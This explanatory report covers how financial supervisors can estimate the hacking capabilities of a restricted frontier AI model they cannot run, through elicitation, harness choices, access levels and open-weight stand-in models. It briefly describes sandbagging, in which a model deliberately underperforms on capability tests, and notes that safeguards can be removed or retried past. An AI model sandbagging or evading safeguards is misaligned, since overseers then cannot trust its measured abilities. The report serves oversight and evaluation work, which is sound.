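# Overseeing capability risks from AI models the overseer cannot run

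## Why supervisors had to judge a model they could not use

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could repair important software before equally capable models became common. The group included few banks and none of the authorities that supervise banks in the euro area, yet within weeks those authorities were telling banks how to prepare.

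The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) decides who may use it, and the people who have to plan for its effects may not have access. Bank supervisors are one kind of overseer, a public authority that must judge a risk, and other overseers can face the same difficulty. Finance is the best documented case. Supervisors there already had legal powers over the firms at risk and questioned them immediately, and several supervisors said publicly what they could not find out.

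### Who could use the model

The access programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, the only bank. The programme also included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the total at roughly 50. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

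*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post that Anthropic published the same day, reported that company engineers with no security training had asked the model for an attack overnight and found a working one the next morning. The post attributed this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to specific training. Some press reports wrongly described Mythos as a model designed to find flaws. The distinction matters to supervisors because, if the skill arrives with general progress, other developers' next models will probably have it too, and supervisors will face the same question with each of them.

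Other large American banks also had the model. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, reported that the chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had confirmed on earnings calls that their banks had access, and that unnamed sources said Citigroup and Bank of America had it too. They also reported that senior bankers and regulators in Europe said they knew of no European financial institution with access.

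Public authorities had unequal access to Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran the model and judged it a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. British ministers could therefore draw on their own government's tests when they warned companies about the model on 15 April, in Kendall and Jarvis's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The US Treasury was still seeking access for its technology team in mid-April, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had by then summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, had no access. According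 to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*, its president, Christine Lagarde, said in May that this put the ECB at a disadvantage.

There was a case for keeping the list short. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers might gain first if developers released them carelessly. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, agreed that limited access was right for now, and added that everyone was trying to get in. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have the model, partly to keep competition fair, according to Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These arguments were mostly about banks. A supervisor wants a model to measure it, and giving access to a few dozen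 authorities would spread it far less than giving access to thousands of banks.

### Running a model, and the ways to release one

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are produced by training and determine how the model responds to any input. Running the model means loading the weights onto specialised chips, which compute an answer. Developers seldom give customers the weights of their strongest models. Instead, customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The banks in Project Glasswing had only this kind of access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

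To test whether a model could find security flaws, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a short request to find one. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It finished with either a bug report and a demonstration attack or a statement that it had found nothing. The researchers ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file. An overseer that can run the model can repeat this test on the software it cares about, with its own instructions and budget. An overseer that can't run it has to rely on someone else's choice of software and account of the results.

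How much an overseer can do depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable chips can download, run and modify it. A public model stays on the developer's servers, where anyone who accepts the terms can use it, usually for a fee, and the developer can watch for misuse or withdraw the model at any time. Mythos Preview was a restricted model, which also stays on the developer's servers but is available only to customers the developer has picked.

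Public models normally come with safeguards, which make a model refuse dangerous requests or block its answers. Anthropic wrote that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely, and that it would try them first on a less dangerous model. Safeguards limit what users can get from a model but don't remove its underlying abilities. Someone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards, and a determined user of a public model may find a way around them. So when a public model refuses a supervisor's attack task, the supervisor sees that the safeguards worked on that request but learns very little about what the model can do.

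### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses such a flaw. For the OpenBSD flaw, it was a particular sequence of network messages. Finding a flaw does not guarantee an exploit. For example, Carlini and colleagues described another flaw, in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, for which the model failed to produce a working exploit.

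A patch is an update that removes a security flaw from software. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while the software's makers do not know about it, and an N-day once it is public but some users have not installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that N-days are dangerous because the patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong, while every machine that has not installed it remains open to attack. The paper calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

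Banks are exposed on both counts because they run much software that other companies wrote. A bank usually cannot fix a zero-day in a supplier's software and has to wait for the supplier's patch. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Neither a bank outside the programme nor its supervisor could look up which of the bank's systems had these flaws.

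### What supervisors said, and what they knew

The ECB's supervisors started by collecting information about the model so that they could ask banks how well prepared they were, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model* (2026). Three European supervisory sources told Sims and colleagues that they were not yet overly concerned and were assessing the model through their existing work on cyber resilience.

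Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at the Bundesbank, told the Reuters reporter Reinhard Becker (2026) on 29 April that the banks he had met were acutely aware of the threat, but that without access to the model they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Such a bank may know its own systems well and still be unable to rank its repairs by which flaws an attacker with the model would reach first. Its supervisor then has no measurement to check the bank's plans against. Theurer wanted the European Commission and national governments to officially ask Anthropic or the United States for the technology. He also worried that firms "could potentially become dependent on state assistance".

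The tone had sharpened by 13 May, when Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, called the model a game-changer in *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview in the ECB's newsletter. He said the model found and exploited flaws by itself at a new speed and scale, combined minor flaws into serious attacks, and turned patches into exploits within hours. Carlini and colleagues had described all three kinds of ability in April. Elderson presented this as the ECB's "current understanding", which the ECB could not check by experiment. He said lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction", and that banks should look for flaws with the AI tools they already had and treat even minor flaws as urgent.

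Besides access, many supervisors lacked data on the industry's use of AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026, before the Mythos announcement. Of the 120 in the data-collection sample, 24% collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. Only about 13% collected data on AI-related cyber risks and defences, which would matter most after the announcement. The authorities also had less experience of the technology than the firms they oversaw. Among authorities, 20% reported advanced adoption of AI in their own work, against 40% of firms, and 24% used no foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build their own tools).

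These figures are self-reported, and participation was voluntary. If authorities interested in AI were more likely to respond, the true shares are even lower. The figures also measure data collection and everyday use, not skill in testing a model for attacks, so they can't establish how many authorities would have benefited much from Mythos Preview if Anthropic had offered it. They suggest but don't prove that few would have, at least at first. They do show that many authorities lacked basic information about the AI used by the firms they supervised.

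### What a bank supervisor can order

A supervisor can demand information from a bank, send inspectors, require it to correct weaknesses by a certain date, and make it hold extra capital against risks that the standard rules do not cover. It cannot create new obligations, because, as Elderson explained in the same interview, binding duties come from EU regulations and from the national laws that carry out EU directives, while the ECB's guides only set out expectations. A bank may ignore every good practice in a guide and still comply, provided that its own practices suit its risks better. The supervisor's powers also do not cover a company whose model attackers might use against a bank, so although the ECB could tell a bank to repair its systems, it could not require Anthropic to let anyone run Mythos Preview.

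The main EU law here is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and others to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption of their information and communication technology (ICT), according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Under Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, firms that the authorities select must carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, or more often if the authority asks. The test is an authorised attack on a firm's live systems, modelled on real attackers and followed by the firm's supervisor. *AI & Banks*, from the French AI news site ActuIA, points out that Article 26 does not require supervisors to secure the tools that tested firms would need. DORA also covers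 some suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 critical ICT providers for direct oversight. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA* (2025), describes them as cloud, data-centre, network and financial-technology companies. The authorities began from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). That is a sensible way to find the companies on which banks depend, but it will not find a developer that sells banks nothing and whose model threatens them from outside.

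An overseer that cannot use a model has four substitutes for testing it directly. It can run stand-in tests, which means testing an open-weight model that it can download and using the results to draw inferences about the model it cannot use. It can read the developer's own test results, mainly in the system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model at release. It can rely on an outside tester, a government institute or private organisation that the developer has allowed to test the model. Or it can work with lagged access, which means getting access later than others or only to an older or more restricted version.

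## What the overseer needs to estimate, and what running the model would show

The danger that a model poses to a supervised firm depends on four quantities:

- the capability ceiling, which is the most the model can do on a given task with good tools, a stated budget and its safeguards off
- availability, meaning who can use that capability, and from when
- exposure, meaning how many of the firm's systems have flaws that an attacker with the model could find and reach
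- defences, meaning how well the firm would notice an attack, contain it and recover

These factors roughly multiply. A model that could break into any bank does no harm while no attacker can use it, and a firm with few reachable flaws and good monitoring may avoid serious harm even when many attackers have the model. The factors also affect each other. When a stronger model appears, flaws that nobody could exploit before add to a firm's exposure, even though the firm has changed nothing.

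Running the model measures only the capability ceiling. The test in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw could not show Carlini and colleagues when a criminal group would have an equally good model. That depends on Anthropic's choice of customers, whether somebody steals the weights and how fast other developers catch up. The test also could not show them how many machines at a particular bank run OpenBSD, or whether the bank's staff would notice an intruder.

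A bank that had the model could also learn something about its exposure by running the model on its own systems. But a supervisor with only the model does not have the bank's code, and the bank itself often does not have the code for software it buys from suppliers.

### How testers draw out what a model can do

Even the upper limit of a model's capabilities is hard to measure. A tester has to get the model to show what it can do, a process researchers call elicitation, and every choice in that process affects the result.

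One choice is whether to test the model with its safeguards on. A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the classifiers, separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. With safeguards on, a refusal can look like inability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers can better tell the two apart if they can read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A second test with safeguards on is still worth running, because comparing the two results shows how much of the capability an ordinary customer could reach, which is relevant to availability.

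The tester then needs software around the model, often called a harness. It determines which tools the model can use, how much information carries over from one request to the next, and what happens when the record of the model's work grows too long, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. For a hacking task, the tools might include a copy of the target program and a way to run it. Without them, the model can only predict from the source code whether its attack would work.

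The instructions also affect the result. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, spread their search across the whole program by pointing each copy of Mythos Preview at a different file. Nobody can try every instruction, so the result depends partly on which ones the tester thought of.

The tester also sets a budget, usually counted in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A larger budget costs more but lets the model reason for longer and test more ideas. A single score therefore measures performance at only one budget, and the UK's AI Security Institute plots performance across a range of budgets.

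Finally, the tester decides how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded only 70% of the time on a single attempt would get that score, because 1 − 0.3^4 is 0.992. (If the tasks varied in difficulty, the single-attempt rate would have to be higher.)

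The figure an overseer should use depends on the attack. Someone looking for an exploit on a private copy of the software can keep trying until one works, but an intruder on a bank's live network may set off an alarm at the first failure.

All these choices apply to one kind of task at a time. Willison also listed GPT-6 Astra's results on two tests of writing exploits, 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, so "the model's hacking score" could mean either number.

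### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, provides some of the best public evidence on how much the setup matters. A model plays simple two-dimensional puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The games do not involve hacking, but like a long attack, they require many steps in an unfamiliar system, and a model that forgets what it has tried will do badly.

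The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The adapted setup preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

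ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both setups. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. The model therefore scored far higher in the adapted setup with reasoning switched off than in the standard setup at maximum effort. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run. Anyone who tests a model in a poor harness may therefore underestimate its skill and overestimate what an attack would cost.

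ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The setup can even change which model looks stronger. Faisal put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% in the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, without giving the setup for either score. An overseer who had only this table would see how the two models rank in one setup and would not know that the other setup reverses the order.

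The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that fair comparison between models requires a standard setup without any one company's special settings. OpenAI preferred the settings in its own products, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, because they match real use. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but an overseer who wants to know what an attacker could do should give more weight to the adapted score, because attackers will use the best setup they can get, and here an ordinary product included it. Outsiders can build good setups too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, a model listed at 30.16% in ARC Prize's table.

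A score therefore depends on both the model and the test setup. When a developer or tester reports that a model solved 60% of a set of attack tasks, the overseer also needs to know the tools, memory settings, budget, number of attempts and state of the safeguards.

### Random and systematic error

Random error scatters results on both sides of the truth and shrinks as the tester runs more tests. Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, so running more tests of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

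Suppose that a model with a good harness can complete 70% of one kind of attack task. An overseer tests it with a harness that loses the model's notes, with which it can complete only 40%. With 100 tasks, the measured score will usually fall between 30% and 50% because of chance. With 2,500 tasks, the range narrows to between 38% and 42%. The larger test is more precise, but both tests underestimate what the model can do with a good harness by an average of 30 percentage points.

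The typical total error is the square root of *b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *b* is the systematic error, *p* the success rate in the test as run and *n* the number of tasks. Here *b* is 30 percentage points and *p* is 0.4. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 2,500 reduces the total error only from 30.4 points to 30.0. An overseer who fixed the harness and ran only 100 tasks would have a typical error of about 4.6 points.

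The ARC-AGI-3 results show both kinds of error. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning off but, oddly, only 17.5% at low effort. Without repeat runs, it is hard to say whether a little reasoning hurt or the model was unlucky. Luck cannot explain the difference between the setups, because the adapted setup scored at least 35 points higher at all six effort levels.

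Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. A working exploit proves that the model can produce one, but a failure may come from poor tools, a refusal, a small budget or real inability. Tests can also overestimate capability, for instance when the model has seen the answers in training or the test systems are easier to attack than real ones. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time helps with both kinds of error, because testers can repeat runs and find out why some failed.

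### Degrees of access

"Running the model" can mean anything from using a customer account to inspecting the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the tester gets. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some ability to retrain the model, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. The paper combines the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3.

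| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses | Time | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, read its reasoning, use helpful-only versions, switch off filters | The model's standing instructions, an outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | The model can do at least this much, and has these obvious weaknesses |
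| AL2 | Also retrain it on new data, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word | Also test methods and tool settings | At least 20 working days | A closer estimate of the ceiling, and of how well safeguards hold under attack |
| AL3 | Also read and alter its internal states, inspect the filters directly | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate, with a check for hidden abilities and on the developer's own results |

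An ordinary customer account provides less access than AL1. The tester can't begin until the developer releases the model. Even then, the safeguards stay on and can hide the model's full capabilities, and usage limits may keep the number of tests too small for reliable statistics. A supervisor with such an account can therefore use the model but can't learn much from its failures.

At AL1 the tester can rule out refusals as a cause of failure but still depends on finding the right instructions. AL2 reduces both sampling error and systematic error. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer 2% of the time, a tester who samples 50 answers has a 36% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the model's probabilities can estimate the rate directly. This works best for short answers, because an attack that takes hundreds of steps has no single probability to look up. Retraining reduces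 systematic error because it can bring out an ability that the tester's instructions missed. If the model still fails after retraining, inability becomes a more likely explanation.

AL3 also helps detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The model's internal states may reveal an ability that doesn't show in its answers. But the evidence for this comes from open models, and when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside tester had tried white-box access on a closed one.

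More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. Seeing the model's probabilities can save time because the tester needs fewer samples, but a tester with only a week can make little use of many internal reports. Short deadlines were common. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, yet the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. So even testers with good contacts could fall short of AL1.

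Definitions of white-box access also vary. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) count the weights and training data as part of it. Charnock and colleagues include work done through the developer's servers, without the weights leaving them. A supervisor negotiating for access would therefore do better to list what it needs than to ask for a level by name. It would find little guidance written for its position, since Hurel and colleagues deliberately excluded access by government regulators from their study.

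### What to ask of a substitute

An overseer can put the same questions to each of the four substitutes for running the model.

For each source of evidence, the overseer should establish what goes in, including the version of the model, the setup, the tasks and who chose them. It should also establish what comes out and which of the four quantities that result describes. A percentage of tasks solved describes the ceiling, so an overseer that treats it as a measure of a bank's exposure has made a mistake even if the test itself has no errors. Finally, the overseer should ask which way the source tends to err and how it could notice the error.

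OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests an answer to the last question. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This mismatch led OpenAI's researchers to examine the model's attempts, where they found the lost reasoning. An overseer that cannot run a model can still compare a surprising score with other evidence about the model, but it needs someone to provide the logs to find the cause.

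## Testing open-weight models as stand-ins

An overseer can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, which gives it most of the access that Charnock and colleagues call AL3. It can retrain the model, read its internal states, keep every log and take as long as it likes. It can also run the model on its own machines, so a bank's confidential code never has to leave them. But the model the overseer needs to assess is a closed one, so the results help only if they can support a defensible estimate for that model.

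### The procedure

Rankings of open models differ by task, so the overseer starts by picking the strongest one for the kind of harm that worries it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai first for hacking in October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI first for general ability in December. A bank supervisor should begin with the hacking ranking, but should also test Kimi K3.1 Pro because it came out after Lee and Barry made that ranking.

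Next the overseer has to get the model running properly. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains how it did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. To rule out a faulty installation, it checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. Even leaving out a form of words that Z.ai supplied lowered GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5–10%.

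Refusals interfere with testing less than they do with closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it got past occasional refusals from another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by trying again.

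The overseer then adds tools and a harness, as it would for any model, and may train the model further on the kind of task it wants to test. GLM-5.3 shows how much training can add. Z.ai let it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The gain is visible on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives a model the flawed version and the patch, and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base network, yet Z.ai's own score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, as EvoLink points out. An overseer that tested GLM-5.2 as downloaded in June would have measured less than half the score that developers could get from the same base by August.

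OpenAI did a similar exercise in 2025 with gpt-oss, its own open model. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, to find out how dangerous someone with the weights could make it. The version meant for release had scored zero on one set of written questions only because it refused to answer them. But OpenAI was measuring the risk from gpt-oss itself, and newer open models overtook it long ago.

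The tasks should resemble the attacks the overseer has in mind. For a bank, they might include turning a supplier's patch into an exploit, or getting from one infected laptop to the payment system. Testing the open model on these tasks gives the overseer scores, which the overseer still has to convert into an estimate for the closed model.

### Calibrating with older frontier models

Developers usually let anyone pay to use their older frontier models, even when they restrict the newest. The overseer can therefore run several generations of closed models on its tasks, alongside the open ones, and measure how scores rise from one generation to the next. But the public versions have safeguards, whereas CAISI could test closed models with their external filters off. If the older closed models refuse some tasks, their scores will be too low, and the open model will look closer to the frontier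 than it is.

To put all the models on one scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. For example, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of hard hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. Their odds of success were 0.65 and 1.91, a ratio of about 2.95. If every puzzle were equally hard, the gap would be 400 × log₁₀ 2.95, or about 188 points.

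CAISI could do this because it had run Mythos Preview. An overseer that cannot run the closed model has at best some published general scores for it, so it needs a second relation between general ability and hacking ability. It can fit a straight line, cyber score = *a* + *b* × general score, to the models with both scores, then use the line to estimate the closed model's cyber score.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough trial of this. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the same scores, 169 on the general index and 171 on the cyber index. The older GPT-5.4 scored 157 on the cyber index and, in Epoch AI's data from May, 156 on the general index. A line through these points predicts a cyber score of about 159 for GPT-5.5, which had a general score of 158, but its actual cyber score was 162. The three-point error equals the gap between GPT-5.5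 and Mythos Preview, which scored 165. The trial is rough because it mixes figures from two dates and uses very few models, whereas CAISI used 35 for its general scale.

The choice of general tests matters as well. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
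| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so their scores don't show which is the best hacker. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at building exploits, but an overseer that calibrated on tests like the mathematics one would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was almost as good. The two hacking tests also rank the models differently, with GPT-5.5 leading on the puzzles but far behind on exploits. An overseer worried about exploits should therefore calibrate on exploits, and keep replacing its tests as models reach the top of them. GPT-6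 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer be used to distinguish the best closed models.

Extending the line beyond the known models is riskier still. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them on building exploits, and plotted scores against time. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An overseer that had fitted a line to the older models in March and extended it to April would have underestimated Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed supervisors, by about seven months of progress.

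A small difference on an index may also not show up in real work. Mantell and Stewart described a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the general index. Open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, where closed models did best. Research and design work differs greatly from hacking, but the result is a reason for overseers to put wide margins on estimates based on an index.

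### How far behind the open models are

Most estimates measure the gap between open and closed models in months. Researchers take the best open model's score and find the date when a closed model first reached it.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared the general ability of open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had put the gap in general ability at four months, up from three in October 2025.

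The newest estimate of the hacking gap is six to seven months, from Lee and Barry in October. In July, UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured through most of 2025. The hacking gap narrowed while the general gap widened slightly over roughly the same period, so an overseer can't assume that one tracks the other.

| Source and date | Open model and skill | Closed model it matched | Gap in months | Gap in scores |
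|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 337 against 368 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 | 160 against 171 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | – |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 21.4% against 57.2% on ExploitBench |
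| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | GPT-5.2 | 6 | – |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general | – | 4 | 8 points on average |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag at different dates. UK AISI measures it on the day the open model came out, while Lee and Barry counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, when GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were about five and four months old. GLM-5.3 was therefore only four or five months behind by UK AISI's method, well within the institute's range. Raschka gives both counts for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days at release and 93 days a month later. The longer count is the relevant one for a supervisor, who needs to know how old the evidence is today.

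The choice of tasks accounts for more of the variation in how far behind open models appear. GLM-5.2 was further behind on UK AISI's long attacks than on its short tasks, though the institute treats the long ones as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Whether a test is public also matters. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because private testers often rent Chinese models from hosting companies that may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting GLM-5.2 itself.

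Researchers also differ on which closed models to count. Raschka includes only those the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That rule is sensible for someone choosing a product, but it leaves out the restricted model an overseer is worried about, so the true gap is larger than the measured one.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months old, with an index score of 51, while the best closed model scored 60. When the best closed models improve sharply, the lag in months may hardly change at first even though the gap in ability has grown. Lambert (2026) adds in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number obscures which abilities the models have.

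Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by estimating how long the tasks they can do would take a human. According to The Decoder, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The best open models could therefore handle attack tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could handle.

### Small models and the flaws Mythos found

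Soon after the Mythos announcement, some outside researchers tried a different stand-in test. They gave small open models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked what was wrong with it. The security startup AISLE reported that some of the models recognised several of the flaws, according to Epoch AI's review of the evidence. If models that anyone can run cheaply could spot these flaws, perhaps Mythos Preview was a smaller step than it seemed.

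The obvious objection is that the researchers had already done the hard part, which is finding the one flawed piece of code among a large program's thousands of files, nearly all of which are fine. Giving a model only that piece also more or less tells it that there is something to find.

Defenders of the tests can fairly reply that software can point a model to the code. Carlini and colleagues themselves directed each copy of Mythos Preview to a different file, and anyone can write a script that shows a small model every file in turn. A small model costs so little to run that checking every file is affordable.

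The reply works only if the model does not flag sound code. Suppose a program has 5,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model recognises eight of the ten but also flags 5% of the sound files. An expert then has to check about 258 reports, of which about 250 are false alarms. A test that uses only flawed code would show an 80% success rate but no false alarms. An overseer repeating these tests should include plenty of sound code and count the false alarms.

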